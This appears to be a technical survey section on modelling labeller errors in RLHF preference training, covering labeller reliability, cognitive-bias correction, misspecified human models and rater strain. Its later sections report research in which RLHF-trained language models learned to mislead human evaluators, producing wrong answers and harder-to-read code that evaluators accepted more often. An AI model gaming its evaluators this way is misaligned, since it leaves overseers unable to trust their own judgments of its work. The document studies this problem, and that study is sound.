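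Daniels-Koch and Freedman (*The Expertise Problem*, 2022) let $\beta$ depend on both the labeller and the comparison. They simulated four labellers, each most reliable in one region of the task, and used their answers to train a system that controls a walking figure. Picking labellers at random gave an average final reward of 259, while always asking the labeller with the highest $\beta$ gave 890. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the five runs varied so much that the size of this gain is uncertain.

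Some comparisons had no suitable labeller because the two options fell into different specialities. A chatbot developer would have the same problem if one reply relied on a medical argument and the other on a legal one.

The system also had access to every labeller's $\beta$, which no organiser has. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say their first attempts to solve this problem suggest it is hard. *REALM* (2026) estimates one reliability for each labeller while it trains the model, without gold items. Its ranking of the labellers matched the true one in all fifteen tests. On tasks with more than two possible answers, it estimated the reliability of the best labellers as between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. On a task with two answers, its estimate for a labeller with the same true reliability was 0.28. Reliable and unreliable labellers behave most alike when there are only two answers,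 as in preference comparisons, so their reliability is only weakly identifiable.

### Lowering β for suspicious choices

Some questions mislead even reliable labellers. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who cares deeply about social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set $\beta$ separately for each comparison to reduce the influence of such answers.

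A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The reliability is then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. In the main experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. A choice with a $D$ of 0.3 therefore gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and a choice with a $D$ of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

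The score applies to the chosen answer, not the question, so an answer that avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight. In a smaller experiment, a version that scored only the answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 9% for one that scored only the question, which was about the same as with no correction.

For the main experiment, Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases and reduced each to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated labellers by marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model.

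| Training | Correct answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| β lowered for suspicious choices | 67.6% |

Fixed $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1. The formula predicts this, because a constant $\beta$ can't change which answer gets the higher score. With five biased comparisons for every correct one, the new method still reached 53.5%. A test of truthfulness on other questions showed no significant loss.

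The method succeeded because every training question came with one correct comparison alongside the three biased ones. A $\beta$ near zero removed most of the biased comparisons, so the correct one determined the result. Since $\beta$ stays between 0 and 1, it never reverses a label. If all the simulated labellers had chosen the biased answer, the method would have had no correct comparisons to learn from.

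The gain also depended on how reliably the judge identified the biased answer. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed $\beta$ on the 21 biases where the judge did so more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it did so less than 55% of the time. The judge consistently picked the wrong answer for certain biases, which the experimenters corrected with 20 gold items per bias, or about 580 in all.

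A judge that can tell the biased answer from the correct one could supply the labels itself. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random values of $\beta$, but not with a reward model trained directly on the judge's choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the labellers' answers added anything to the judge's.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

Any model of labellers will be somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a small mistake in such a model can cause a large mistake in the inferred rewards. It studies learning from demonstrations, in which a learner watches someone act and infers what that person wants.

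Their first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, there is always a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose rewards the learner gets badly wrong. The example is contrived, because this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

Their second theorem covers people whose choices respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Then

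$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true rewards and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed model, and $c$ is larger when choices reveal more about the rewards. The left side is a squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

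Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate. This supports working on better models of people, although nobody in the study compared two options, as labellers do in preference training.

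A large bias can do harm despite the guarantee. In the example of the longer reply, choices respond smoothly to quality, yet the inferred gap is off by a full point and has the wrong sign.

A wrong assumption about irrational behaviour may do more harm than the behaviour itself. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner inferred rewards far less accurately when it treated every kind of irrational person as merely noisy than when it knew the type of irrationality. For example, one simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A learner that assumes this person is merely noisy concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

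*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers learners that are wrong about which options a person could choose from. A shopper who can't assess the cheaper of two packages may buy the flashy one, and the learner infers a taste for flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the learner takes the person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what they want.

### Modelling what the labeller believes

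*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling labellers' beliefs directly. It begins with an early experiment in which labellers watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A standard reward model trained on these approvals learns to reward hovering in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the labeller believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval counts in favour of grasping instead.

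In the theory, a labeller's score adds up the value of each feature they believe is present. Let $R_g$ be the value of grasping and $R_h$ the value of hovering. If the labeller believes that a video shows these to the extents $e_g$ and $e_h$, the score is

$$e_g R_g + e_h R_h$$

Suppose the labeller gives the misleading video a score of 1, believing that it shows a full grasp and no hovering. Then $R_g$ is 1, but $R_h$ is still unknown. A second video, filmed from the side, makes the hovering obvious and gets a score of 0, so $R_h$ is 0. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if every set of features that can really occur can be matched by adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs that the videos produce.

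Background knowledge can supply some of the information that the labels lack. In another of their examples, the labeller sees a small grid only from below and can't distinguish certain scenes from their mirror images. The rewards still have a unique solution if the developer can assume that mirrored scenes are equally good.

A belief model can turn approval of a bad output into evidence against it, which a low $\beta$ can't do. But the developer must know what labellers believe about each output. Lang and Forré suggest estimating these beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model, whose features would only have to be rich enough to express the labeller's, but they report no experiments. It would be easier to start by asking labellers what they think an output does before asking how good it is, and checking some of those answers.

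### Changes in the labeller's state

Labellers' preferences may also shift while they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out a framework for auditing such shifts. They hypothesise that labellers under sustained strain, for example after reading many accounts of abuse, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

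Let $p_0$ be the usual probability of preferring the comforting reply, $\delta$ the change under strain, and $f$ the share of comparisons that people make under strain. The overall preference rate is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain raises the preference rate for the comforting reply by 15 percentage points in a fifth of comparisons, an overall rate of 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits this rate scores the comforting reply 0.12 points higher than the alternative, and more labels won't remove the difference.

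Shared conditions make the shift harder to measure. If people work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, 1,000 labellers provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. Held-out comparisons from the same workforce would contain the same shift.

The framework lists signs to look for in existing data, such as preferences that drift within a session or change after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after controlling for topic, chatbot version and guideline changes.

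Nobody has yet tested the framework on real preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's values for $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrations, and most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing replies. They plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, an openly available language model, and measure how comforting the answers are, but they report no results. The pilot could show whether the measures work, but it can't test the effect of strain on people, because an AI model provided the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tülu's training data.

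A company with its own labellers could run a more direct test by placing the same comparisons at random points in different people's sessions. Detecting a change from 50% to 65% would require roughly 170 independent answers per condition, and more if people in the same group tend to shift together.

### Training changes the mistakes

An error model is fitted to the mistakes that labellers made on the outputs they saw. As in debate, training then favours outputs where labellers miss flaws and the error model fails to predict that they will. The training that the error model was meant to improve can therefore make it out of date.

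*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same argument about AI-written research and adds that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those people make. For instance, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers wouldn't think to check for that, and an error model built from psychology or old labels would contain no example of it.

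Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two language models, small by today's standards, with RLHF and had labellers judge their outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

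The question-answering model was trained in two ways, once against a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once against one built from general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed their two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and training reward | Labellers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
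|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, labellers approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, although the models were barely more accurate. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

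Wen and colleagues did not fit an error model, but their results show how one would have failed. In the first row, a model fitted before training would have predicted that labellers accept 41% of wrong answers, but after training they accepted 65%. If those rates applied to every wrong answer and labellers erred independently, a majority vote of seven labellers would have accepted 31% of wrong answers before training and 80% afterwards.

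Individual warning signs also changed. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the student's tests, and the code was harder to read. On the questions, more people accepted wrong answers with complete confidence, so an error model that relied on confidence would have become less accurate.

In the same study, a detector that uses a model's internal activity almost perfectly recognised a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the programs from this experiment. An error model that works on simulated biases, like those in the experiment by Horter and colleagues, might likewise fail on mistakes that arise on their own during training. Training could also favour biased answers that the judge fails to recognise.

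### Keeping the error model up to date

In the same study, models that Wen and colleagues trained on whether outputs were actually correct became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm came from training on a flawed reward, so an error model that makes the reward more accurate should leave less for training to exploit.

Refitting the error model regularly is an obvious response to changing outputs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is fairly optimistic about the change from training to use, because a system can keep learning from the new data. But refitting an error model also requires new gold items.

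These outputs have to come from the current chatbot, since older ones contain the mistakes of its predecessors. The paper suggests two possible sources of checkable tasks. One is work that experts can easily check but other people can't. The other is recently completed research, whose known results the AI system has not seen in training.

A large change takes fewer labels to detect than a small one. An organiser needs about 65 wrong answers from each version of the chatbot, each judged by one labeller, to detect a rise from 41% to 65% in the share of wrong answers that labellers accept. Detecting a rise of five percentage points takes about 1,500 from each version. Organisers should therefore compare each version with the first as well as with the one before, because five successive rises of five points would add up to 25 points.

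Developers can also limit how far training moves the chatbot. The usual way is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from the original model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula for the ideal result: if an error adds $\Delta r$ to a reply's score, it multiplies the odds of that reply relative to another by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies have a flaw that labellers miss, and the reward model scores these replies one point above all the others. After training, their share depends on the penalty:

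| Strength of the penalty, λ | Replies with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 53% |

If labellers wrongly approve 70% of the flawed replies and make mistakes on 10% of the others, their overall error rate rises from 11% before training to 42% with the weakest penalty. With the strongest penalty, it rises only to 13%, so an older error model would stay roughly accurate for longer.

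Choosing the penalty still requires some independent measure of quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations in which a larger reward model stood in for the truth, and the reward model's score kept rising after quality by that measure had begun to fall. A strong penalty also limits real improvement. When $\lambda$ is 1, the share of replies with the extra point would rise from 2% to only 5% even if those replies were truly better than the rest.
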